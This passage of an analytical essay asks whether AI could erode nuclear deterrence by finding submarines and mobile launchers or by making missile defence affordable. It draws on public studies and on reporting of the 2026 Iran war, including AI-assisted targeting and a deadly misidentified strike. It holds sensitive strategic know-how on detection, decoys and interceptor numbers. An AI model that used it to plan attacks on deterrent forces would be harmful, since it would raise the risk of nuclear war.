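Searching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres once a day would also take more than 8,000 lidar satellites, even under clear skies. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to sample a single line of sea closely enough to notice a submarine. Missile submarines are about 170 metres long, so lines 100 metres apart would cross most of them. At that spacing, a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would cover about 60,000 square kilometres a day, but only about 2% of that, or 1,200 square kilometres, would fall within the patrol area.

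A state able to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as Pimpale imagines, could presumably launch 8,000 lidar satellites as well. But if they scanned each area only once a day, it would still have to search the 45,000-square-mile circle in the example. More satellites, or wider beams with more powerful lasers, would shorten the time between scans. The combined system is therefore physically possible if submarines stay shallow enough. Rivals would see it from the start, though, and could respond by sending their submarines deeper, jamming the satellites or filling the sea with false targets.

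*Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study of sensing technology up to the 2050s, warns that the task of avoiding detection may become "insuperable". It considers broad fields of science instead of particular sensors, which allows for surprises but makes the forecast hard to check. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute told O'Connor that growing fleets of underwater drones would make the seabed more transparent over time. She pointed to Ukraine's drone attack on a Russian submarine in December 2025, but that submarine was in harbour, so the attack is weak evidence about finding one at sea.

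### The Cold War and the defender's answer

The US Navy once tracked many of the Soviet Union's missile submarines. American attack submarines, whose job is to hunt ships and other submarines, picked them up as they left port and followed them on patrol. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The American submarines could do this because they were quieter than the Soviet ones and could keep up with them undetected.

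The Soviet Union answered by building quieter submarines and by keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that its ships, aircraft and attack submarines could guard. Longer-range missiles made the bastions possible because the submarines no longer had to cross the ocean to reach their targets. In 1986 the United States openly planned to send attack submarines into the bastions during a war. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 by 2022.

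China now uses a similar approach. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, puts the range of its JL-3 submarine missile at about 10,000 kilometres. The missile can therefore reach Seattle from the shallow Bohai Gulf near Beijing, but not from the South China Sea, where deeper water offers better hiding places. Chinese submarines have become harder to follow. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s submarine dominance is under threat*, American submariners used to joke that they could hear them from the US west coast, but the joking has given way to alarm.

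Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take today to find five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. In this calculation, the searchers know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, detect every submarine within 10 kilometres and meet no resistance. Even so, they need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine, and their chance of finding all five by then is 77%. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10%.

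The defender would be searching too. Suppose that, on average, the hunter finds a submarine every 60 days and the defender's sensors find a hunter every 20 days. The chance that the hunter finds its target first is (1/60)/(1/60 + 1/20), or 25%. The defender can lower that chance further by adding sensors, and can use noisy active sonar freely because it doesn't need to hide. It can also route a missile submarine over friendly microphones to detect anything following it. Mines add to the hunter's risks. Russia has advertised Surrogat, a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. AI could make such decoys more convincing.

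Several states are now building larger sensor networks. Britain's Atlantic Bastion, a programme announced in 2025, is meant to link drones, warships, aircraft and underwater sensors to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. In an early stage called Atlantic Net, companies would run uncrewed sensors for the Royal Navy, and AI would help sort the sonar data. The network would do more to protect Britain's missile submarine from Russian submarines hunting it than to threaten Russia's missile submarines, which can stay in the Barents Sea. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee urged caution about how ready networks of underwater drones are.

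China has a more ambitious plan. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, spreading across the western Pacific. These sensors could make those waters much more dangerous for American attack submarines. But American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, most of it far from Chinese bases.

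### How far to trust the forecasts

Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *AI below the waterline* (2026), a September Brookings study by Jones and David Victor, concludes that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", which link many sensors and weapons, and that stealth will matter more underwater than connectivity.

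These assessments are not all independent, since Stefanick is a fellow at Brookings and thanks Jones for ideas. A more important weakness is that Stefanick assumes sensors will improve at about the same pace on both sides. A state with a large AI lead might find better ways to detect submarines while its rival's defences did not improve, and Stefanick's 20 years could then shrink to a few. His discussion of AI is also old, since the US government cleared his text for release in February 2024.

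The physical limits are the strongest part of his case because they do not depend on who leads in AI. His claim that nobody will find a new signal to detect, or a much better way to combine the known ones, is less secure. According to an article in the Naval Submarine League's archive, any future detector would have to obey physics and information theory, but breakthroughs in submarine detection have happened repeatedly. The Hoover Institution suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s. The evidence supports confidence in American submarines for the next decade or so, but less after that. It supports less confidence in Britain's single submarine on patrol.

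A sea trial could settle the question. A navy would send out several of its own missile submarines, with captains free to dive, slow down and use decoys. A separate team that did not know their routes would have to be able to report every submarine's position at any moment during a whole patrol, accurately enough to aim a weapon. Any navy that succeeded would keep the result secret, but its later behaviour might reveal it. The United States now sends its missile submarines out alone, and the clearest public sign would be a decision to escort them or keep them close to home.

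## Whether AI can find and destroy mobile missiles

A mobile launcher is easier to detect than a submarine because it is a truck on the surface, where radar can pick it up from space. Pimpale rates finding such trucks as the most achievable part of a disarming strike. But a launcher can drive away after a satellite detects it and before a warhead lands. How much AI helps depends on how far it can shorten that delay and how well it works against crews who are trying to fool it. The largest test so far came in 2026, when the United States and Israel hunted Iran's launchers for weeks, with AI in the American targeting system. The results are still in dispute.

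### From first sight to confirmed kill

An attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, strike it before it moves away, and confirm that the strike worked. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that both conditions hold about 30% of the time over land. Synthetic-aperture radar needs neither, and another radar mode detects moving vehicles by the frequency shift in their echoes.

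Cost was once the main obstacle to watching a whole country by radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied large military radar satellites, which would have cost about $1 billion for each extra one. It would have taken 88 of them to cover an area 75% of the time in enough detail to show objects a metre across. A small commercial radar satellite now costs $5 million to $10 million, but surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the 88 would therefore take roughly 8,800 small satellites and cost $44 billion to $88 billion, a saving of at most half. Mass production could cut the price much further, since SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each. Pimpale thinks a state could build a tracking network today without AI, and the United States plans to start launching its own in 2028.

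Identification gets harder when the owner disguises the launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked just like an ordinary articulated truck. Fetter and Sankaran think that even in the sharpest satellite image it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. Suppose a country has 300,000 heavy trucks and the attacker's software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Each complete search would then mistake 30 trucks for launchers, alongside perhaps 50 real launchers, and a good disguise would raise the error rate.

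AI can also help the side hiding the missiles, for instance by generating fake radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters. A rival may also keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software would not be tested against them until a war.

### The time between looks

Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher driving at 60 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of that spot, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If it has to keep to a single road, it is somewhere on a 20 km stretch. An attacker has to allow for the launcher's movement since the last satellite pass and during the attacking missile's flight, which Fetter and Sankaran put at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range weapons.

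The table assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, and it ignores the gaps between neighbouring blasts.

| Delay | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover that area | Warheads to cover a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 12 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 sq km | 45 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | 100 | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 5,027 sq km | 178 | 14 |

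Fetter and Sankaran reach similar numbers. They expect an attacker to need several to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can reach other roads or drive across country. At ten warheads per launcher, destroying China's 132 long-range mobile launchers would take 1,320 warheads, more than a third of the entire US stockpile.

Continuous tracking removes the wait between satellite passes, but launchers can still move while the attacker's missile is in flight. The attacker could strike launchers while they are parked, which works if the crews get no warning, or send new coordinates to the missile mid-flight. The United States has chosen not to equip its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with them or divert the warhead. Its current ballistic-missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the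 missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States would therefore need a new generation of missiles as well as better tracking software.

### Lieber and Press, and their critics

Lieber and Press made the best-known case that technology was making mobile launchers vulnerable, years before the current AI systems existed, with North Korea as their main example. Even now, according to Pimpale, radar satellites pass over a given region only about once every 30 minutes. A launcher can travel 30 km in that time, so a crew that knew the satellites' schedule could drive from one shelter to the next unseen. Lieber and Press, however, expected drones, hidden ground sensors and intercepted signals to help fill the gaps in satellite coverage. They also accepted that rich states could keep their forces safe, at considerable cost.

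AI's role is to combine these many sources. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects no single sensor to provide the breakthrough and thinks AI will be needed to direct the whole system of sensors and pick out targets from its data.

Critics mostly object that this case underrates the defender. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies vastly underestimated how hard launchers would be to track, because they assumed crews would operate less well than they could. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a radar network the United States was then proposing could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles if China took countermeasures. But he also thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was large enough to make up for poor information.

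Pimpale works through how the contest might develop:

1. The attacker builds enough radar satellites to watch the roads without a break.
2. The defender roofs its patrol roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and adds opaque fabric to block cameras.
3. The attacker launches lasers that detect engine exhaust leaking through the roof.
4. The defender seals the tunnels or switches to electric trucks.

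The defender's first move would take only weeks or months, while the attacker's satellites would take years, so the defender should win the early rounds unless the attacker builds its network in secret. But each later round costs the defender more and confines its launchers to a fixed network of tunnels. The United States considered similar schemes for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned them. An attacker that knows where the tunnels are can return to Li's solution of using more warheads.

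### What AI did in Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes three linked systems behind that pace. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude added a reasoning layer within Maven. Lattice, from the weapons maker Anduril, merged sensor data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

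That saving applies to the office work between detecting a target and ordering a strike. A sensor still has to see the launcher, and an aircraft still has to fly to it. There is no public count of the launchers that AI found. In April the White House claimed more than 450 strikes on ballistic-missile targets. That is only about 3% of the 13,000 total, so the total is a poor measure of the hunt for launchers.

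Speed did not prevent misidentification either. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. An exhausted target list can mean either that the enemy has little left or that its remaining weapons have not been found.

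### How many launchers survived

Public estimates of Iran's remaining missile capability disagree widely. The Washington think tank JINSA published the most optimistic one in *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026). A week later, The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported an Israeli figure. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues compared American and Israeli counts in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reported two later American assessments. Another think tank, FDD (2026), then tried to reconcile the numbers.

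| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | JINSA | 100 of 400 | JINSA |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About a third | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% operational, leaving out buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact, possibly counting buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
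| Early May | US intelligence | 70% in one assessment, 75% in another | Oman Observer |
| Late May | FDD | About half | FDD |

Much of the disagreement concerns launchers that were trapped underground. Iran keeps many launchers in tunnels beneath mountains. The United States had few bombs that could reach that deep and wanted to save some of them for a possible war in Asia, so it often sealed the entrances instead. Launchers behind a blocked entrance cannot fire, and Israel did not count them as surviving. But by early May Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites.

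Digging out buried launchers may not explain the whole change. If Iran started with 400 launchers, as JINSA estimated, it had 80 to 100 usable ones in early April by the Israeli count and about 200 intact ones by the American count. The May assessments imply 280 to 300. If the American count for April already included every buried launcher, either Iran gained another 80 to 100 in a month through repair or new production, or analysts had wrongly listed some launchers as destroyed. Such an error seems at least as likely as such fast repair.

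The counts also cover different things. FDD notes that Israeli estimates tend to focus on missiles that can reach Israel and leave out Iran's larger stock of short-range ones. Some Israeli totals count from the previous war. Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran’s Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports* gives about 200 launchers destroyed since June 2025, with dozens more out of action. An intact launcher may also lack a crew willing or able to use it, according to the Institute for the Study of War, cited in The Statesman's *Strikes, desertions, dwindling stockpiles*.

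Iran had recovered once before, after the 12-day war of June 2025. Israeli officials estimated that they had neutralised about two-thirds of Iran's launchers in that war, according to Marine Corps University. Alma Center (2026), an Israeli research group, concluded from satellite images that the damage had disabled the large launch bases only temporarily.

The hunt reduced Iranian missile fire without destroying every launcher. The Pentagon said that attacks had fallen by 90% by 19 March. A crew that has to stay in a tunnel to survive cannot fire often. But Kelly Grieco, an analyst quoted by DW, counted more than 500 ballistic missiles fired in the opening days, before the rate dropped. The later drop matters a great deal in a conventional war, but a nuclear war would have been over before it happened.

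### The Scud hunt of 1991

American aircraft did far worse against Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous military blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, collects the figures from official studies. Iraq is thought to have had about 36 mobile launchers, and it fired 88 missiles. The coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces, and its aircrews and special forces reported destroying around 100 mobile launchers. Afterwards, US military intelligence could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the supposed kills seem to have been decoys, fuel tankers and other vehicles.

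Pilots saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions, but they kept the site in view long enough to attack it on only eight of them. So detecting a launch often wasn't enough to allow an attack. In a prewar test, crews given a launcher's exact coordinates still had less than a 50% chance of finding it.

Even the assessments most favourable to Iran imply that it lost a quarter of its launchers in 2026, or about 100 using JINSA's starting figure. That is a large improvement on 1991. Drones, better radar and Israeli spies contributed to it, and nobody has published evidence showing how much AI did. The ability to confirm losses has improved less, judging by how far apart the estimates remain.

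CSIS warns against relying too heavily on the 1991 Scud hunt as a precedent, because an attacker would prepare far more thoroughly to strike nuclear forces. American commanders thought the Scuds were militarily unimportant and made no plan before the war to search for the mobile ones. Israel, by contrast, spent years preparing its 2025 campaign and smuggled drones into Iran in advance.

### What carries over to China and Russia

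Iran's launchers were easier to hunt from the air than China's or Russia's would be. Israel and the United States had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences by mid-March, according to The Express Tribune, so their aircraft could search for launchers and return. Even then, the Israeli estimate of launchers destroyed barely changed in a week of heavy bombing. China and Russia have much stronger air defences and far more territory, and CSIS doubts that the United States could count on control of the air in a war with China. A disarming strike on either country would have to rely mainly on satellites to find launchers and on missiles to hit them.

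An attack on nuclear missiles would also have to succeed at once. By JINSA's optimistic estimate, the attackers in Iran destroyed 75% of the launchers, but this took almost a week. The same result against China's 132 long-range mobile launchers would leave 33. The attackers in Iran could return the next day for a launcher they had missed, and could learn from each Iranian trick. An attacker facing nuclear missiles would have only minutes for a single attempt, against deceptions it might never have seen.

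Other differences favour the nuclear attacker. A nuclear warhead can destroy a mobile launcher without hitting it directly. More importantly, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and an attacker would not need AI to find them there. CSIS calculates that very few of China's launchers would survive a surprise attack. Its higher estimate, that up to 22 would survive in the 2030s, applies only if China has put the force on high alert.

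The calculation assumes that China would move its launchers to underground sites in a crisis, giving American sensors several chances to detect them on the way. CSIS considers those sites vulnerable because the United States has shown that it can block access to deeply buried facilities with conventional weapons. The 2026 war weakens that argument, since Iran reopened most of its sites within weeks. Blocking the tunnels might still be enough if the United States only needed to delay retaliation while it hunted for the remaining launchers. But it would then need repeated strikes and control of the air, which it had in Iran but could not expect over China.

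CSIS adds that the United States would have to hold back perhaps half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, leaving too few for an attack on China. Conventional cruise missiles could make up some of the shortfall, but a war over Taiwan might already have used them up, and they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China. China's continuing nuclear build-up will add targets.

Much therefore depends on whether the launchers leave their garrisons in time. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to protect them from. AI could increase this danger even if it could never track a launcher on the road. Software that monitors garrisons for fuel deliveries, recalled crews or unusual radio traffic might warn an attacker that dispersal was hours away. Fetter and Sankaran fear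 that a government expecting war would then be tempted to strike first.

On present evidence, AI makes launchers in the open much more vulnerable but does little to threaten those under rock. The threat is most serious for a small force with few places to hide, such as North Korea's. For China, it is serious mainly if an attack comes without warning. Russia is better protected than either country because its arsenal is larger.

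Data from the Iranian campaign could reduce the uncertainty if the United States published where each launcher was when the war began, how long after it left cover a sensor found it, whether software or a person identified it, and whether anyone later inspected the wreck. The most useful figure would be the share of launchers destroyed before they fired any missiles.

A nuclear planner would also want to test the tracking against skilled crews. The United States could send mock launchers across a large test range, give their crews decoys, covers and free choice of route, and ask a separate team to track every launcher continuously for the half hour a missile might take to arrive. Outsiders are unlikely to see the results, but they can watch what China and Russia do once the American tracking satellites begin to fly in 2028. If either country starts roofing over remote roads, or keeps part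 of its force out of garrison in peacetime, its own experts have probably concluded that the satellites work.

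## Whether AI can make missile defence work against a large arsenal

A state that strikes first but misses some of its rival's submarines or launchers has to stop the missiles they fire. Without a first strike, it would have the much larger task of stopping the rival's whole arsenal. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seventy years. It has not yet shown that any of them could stop even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

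### Three chances to intercept

A long-range missile burns its fuel at the start of its flight, in the boost phase, and then coasts. During the boost phase it is large, its exhaust is bright, and it still carries all its warheads, so one hit can stop all of them from reaching their targets. But this phase lasts three to five minutes, or less than three for modern solid-fuel missiles, and an interceptor has to be close enough to reach the missile in that time. A damaged missile may also drop a live warhead on a country along its path.

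In the midcourse phase the warheads coast through space for 20 minutes or more. This gives the defence the most time, but the missile can release decoys alongside the warheads. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because space has no air to slow it. American interceptors in Alaska and California work in this phase, and their few tests have not included realistic decoys.

The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, about 100 km up. Air resistance slows light decoys more than warheads, but the defence has less than a minute left, so each battery can protect only a small area around itself.

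### Why most satellites are in the wrong place

Interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to catch a missile in its boost phase, so planners want to put them in orbit. But a satellite low enough to reach the missile in time cannot stay above one spot, and for most of each orbit it is far from the launch site.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how many space-based interceptors would be needed against North Korea. Against the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuel missile that burns for 289 seconds, an interceptor could reach about 1,000 km from its satellite. A circle of that radius covers less than 1% of the band between 45° north and 45° south, over which the satellites would fly. About 115 evenly spread interceptors would put one in range on average, but according to the study, it would take about 400 to guarantee that one is always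 in range.

The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. That roughly halves the interceptor's reach, so the defence needs four times as many.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

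These figures are optimistic for the defence because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the system leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended. The study does not make the same calculation for Russia or China. Pimpale's 100,000 orbital interceptors, at 1,600 per missile, could engage about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together from one region, or about 30 if each needed two shots. China has 475 launchers for long-range missiles. They are spread over a wide area, so different satellites could engage different missiles, but the shortfall would still be very large.

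Brilliant Pebbles, an American design of the late 1980s, shows how much depends on the assumed burn time. Each interceptor would have sat in a small satellite with its own sensor, so it could have found its target without other satellites. Two of its advocates, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, assumed the defence would have 600 seconds to hit a Soviet SS-18 missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, put the real burn time at 245 to 264 seconds, based on a space rocket converted from the SS-18. By 600 seconds, the missile would have released most of its ten warheads.

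In Canavan and Teller's model, the area an interceptor covers grows with the square of its flying time. If it takes 45 seconds to detect the launch and fire, the correction cuts the flying time from 555 seconds to about 210, so the defence needs about seven times as many satellites. They also assumed a much faster interceptor than engineers could then build.

### What AI could change

AI could do the most to reduce the number of interceptor satellites needed by making the decision to fire itself. Against ten Hwasong-18 missiles, removing a 30-second human decision cuts the number needed from 36,000 to 16,000. But no person would then have time to notice a mistake, and Stein and colleagues warn that a system releasing interceptors after only 15 seconds might attack a peaceful space launch.

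AI cannot remove the whole delay before an interceptor is released. Cloud can hide a missile until it has climbed about 7 km, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so releasing an interceptor within 15 seconds would require better sensors as well as faster software. If a defence achieved this against a missile that burns for 180 seconds, its interceptors would have 165 seconds of flying time instead of 135, and it would need about a third fewer satellites. But the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a rival could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds by accepting a lighter payload. Against those missiles, even with a 15-second release, the defence would need about two and a half times as many satellites as it had before it adopted AI.

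Software also has to assign interceptors to targets. If 20 interceptors each picked one of ten missiles at random, each missile would have a 12% chance of not being targeted. Coordinating the interceptors prevents this, but ordinary software can do the basic matching, so advanced AI would help less here than in judging uncertain tracks.

Telling warheads from decoys is a better use for AI, which might detect small differences in how objects spin, cool or reflect radar. But AI can't tell them apart if a rival makes them look the same to every sensor. It would also need examples to learn from, and a rival can hold back its best decoys, as it can with disguised launchers.

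Cheaper design and manufacture, the basis of Pimpale's case, could matter more than any of this. AI might design lighter electronics and automate much of the engineering, but a faster interceptor still needs more fuel. Doubling its speed from 4 to 8 km a second would roughly quadruple the area it covers, so fewer interceptors would be needed. But with a typical solid fuel, each would weigh at least four times as much for the same payload, which cancels the saving in total weight. The physicists chose 4 km a second because an earlier study had found that it kept the total weight in orbit lowest.

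Lasers could escape some of these limits, because light arrives almost instantly. The American Physical Society cites a calculation that a 3-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile from about 300 km away. The US Army is still trying to develop much weaker lasers, of 100 to 300 kilowatts, to use against drones, aircraft and rockets. The society expects that no laser will be able to destroy a long-range missile in its boost phase within 15 years. That forecast would be less reliable if AI greatly sped up the research.

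### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build such a defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, which the Pentagon calls Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower first goal in September 2026. By 2028 Golden Dome would link existing systems to protect against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

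Golden Dome's official price is $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly does what Trump ordered. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's design has 7,800 satellites in orbit at $22 million each, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Drag pulls each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years. This layer costs $743 billion, and without it the total falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026).

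The physicists estimate that 16,000 interceptors would be needed to take one shot at each of ten Hwasong-18s. The CBO's estimate is lower, possibly in part because it assumed a shorter release time, which Stein and colleagues infer was about 15 seconds.

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites a higher estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive version. The estimates are for different systems, so they do not show how much people disagree about the price of any one design. Guetlein says that the CBO priced old technology and that AI, advanced computing and lasers make his design different. David Mosher of the CBO accepts that new technology could lower costs over time, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* reports that he told an audience "nobody knows what they're building yet". The Pentagon has refused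 to brief the CBO, so outsiders cannot check the official figure.

Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion to develop the space interceptors. They have tested components on the ground, and flight tests should start in 2027. At the end of November the Pentagon reportedly cut several of them from parts of the contest for poor results. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build hardware. Guetlein has said he will not put the boost-phase interceptors into production if they are unaffordable.

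Funding is also uncertain. The White House asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill, but a Senate committee has proposed $9.4 billion in the regular budget bill. The Senate proposal is not yet law (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026), and the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

### The cost of stopping one more missile

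Pimpale's example, in which a $100,000 interceptor beats a $1 million missile, assumes that one interceptor is enough. A real defender has to buy more, as the table shows. The table is based on two shots per target, as in the CBO's design, the number of satellites in the physicists' study, and an assumed nine decoys per warhead.

| What the defence must allow for | Interceptors per added missile | Cost at $100,000 each | Price at which it matches a $1 million missile |
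|---|---|---|---|
| One shot, always in range | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Two shots | 2 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Two shots at one warhead and nine decoys | 20 | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Two shots from orbit at a slow-burning missile | 800 | $80 million | $1,250 |
| Two shots from orbit at a fast-burning missile | 3,200 | $320 million | about $310 |

Ground-based interceptors could therefore reach a favourable ratio if AI makes them very cheap and helps them ignore decoys, but orbital interceptors are far from one. The table's figures apply if the rival can launch each added missile together with the rest, which would force the defence to enlarge the whole constellation.

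Real missiles cost more than $1 million, and the American Physical Society uses a figure of $20 million for each additional one, based on an American model. The CBO's design needs 780 satellites per missile, at a total cost of about $17 billion, so the defence spends roughly 860 times as much as the attacker. Pimpale's tenfold cost cut would reduce that to 86 times. Even if a warhead, a silo and a crew also raised the price of the missile to $100 million, the ratio would still be 17 to 1, excluding the cost of replacing the first satellites.

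Commercial space companies give some reason to expect larger savings. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million per tonne. At that price, the 240 tonnes needed against a single Hwasong-15 would cost about $720 million, or 36 times as much as the missile. For a Hwasong-18, the defence would cost about 150 times as much as the missile. The physicists doubt that a defence could accept the lower reliability that often comes with such prices. Cheaper rockets would not help much more, because the CBO already assumes a low launch price, and launch makes up less than 5% of the cost of its space layer. Most of the cost is hardware, which Pimpale expects AI to make cheaper.

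### Facing only the survivors

A defence has a much better chance if it only has to stop the missiles left after a first strike, and the sceptics' figures are less decisive in that case. If the strike destroyed nine in ten missiles, the cost ratio at the CBO's prices would be about 86 to 1 instead of 860 to 1, and a tenfold cost cut would reduce it to about 9 to 1. A state that AI had made far richer than its rival might be willing to pay that.

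Crews that survived the strike might also fire at different times, especially if it had damaged their communications. Other satellites move into place about every 200 seconds, so a constellation built to stop one missile could stop several if they were launched further apart than that. About 1,600 interceptors might then be enough. The rival could avoid staggered launches by giving its crews a fixed time to fire if they lost contact.

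Ground-based interceptors can be fired at any missile that comes within range, and can last 20 years or more. The CBO's design includes 180 of them to defend against long-range missiles. In the CSIS model of a strike on China, fewer than 30 working warheads survive. Suppose 30 survive, and each shot has an independent 50% chance of hitting the object it is aimed at.

| What arrives | Objects to shoot at | Shots at each | Warheads that get through |
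|---|---|---|---|
| 30 warheads | 30 | 6 | about 0.5 |
| 30 warheads with 270 decoys | 300 | 0.6 | about 21 |
| The same, if AI rules out 90% of the decoys | 57 | about 3 | about 4 |

In this example, better discrimination between warheads and decoys saves about 17 targets with no extra interceptors. But if the software mistook one warhead in fifty for a decoy, those warheads would get through however many interceptors the defence bought. The interceptors also may not fail independently, since a single countermeasure could defeat them all.

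A 50% chance per shot is plausible against simple targets. David Wright, a physicist who doubts that Golden Dome will work, accepts in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* that interceptors now hit "a pretty high percentage of the time" under good circumstances. Experience of intercepting Iranian missiles is a poor guide to defending against nuclear ones, because a city can survive several conventional warheads getting through.

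Four nuclear warheads could kill millions of people, though supporters of damage limitation would count that as a large improvement on 30. The result also depends on the first strike finding the submarines. According to War on the Rocks, a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. Even without decoys, about 30 would get past the 180 interceptors in this example.

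### How a rival could respond

A rival that expected the defence could do more than build extra missiles. The American Physical Society lists methods that armed forces have already used and that North Korea could probably copy, such as launching cheap decoy rockets alongside the real missiles, releasing warheads before the last stage burns out, or making the upper stages swerve. Russia and China could also use cruise missiles or underwater drones, which a defence against ballistic missiles would not stop.

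A rival could also attack the satellites. It would need to destroy only those within range of its launch sites, a small fraction of the total, and then fire through the gap. Other satellites would fill the gap within minutes, so the rival would have to time its launch well. A surprise attack on the rival might already have destroyed the weapons it needed for this, which is one more reason a defence could work better after a first strike than before one.

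Flight tests from 2027 will show whether an interceptor can get from its satellite to a chosen point in space, but a boost-phase defence also has to be cheap enough. On the CBO's numbers, each satellite would have to cost about $26,000, instead of $22 million, for the defence to cost no more than the $20 million missiles it is meant to stop. If a first strike had already destroyed nine in ten of those missiles, the limit would rise to about $260,000. Contract prices falling towards $260,000 would be good evidence for Pimpale's view.

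The most important test of a midcourse defence would use decoys the defenders have never seen. An independent team would build the decoys, choose the launch time, jam or blind some of the sensors, and repeat the trial often enough to measure how many warheads got through. The Pentagon would probably keep the results secret, so Russian and Chinese engineers would have to make their own estimate. If Russia and China rushed to build missiles that burn out faster, that would suggest they took the space interceptors seriously.

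## Whether AI can disable command networks and break secret communications

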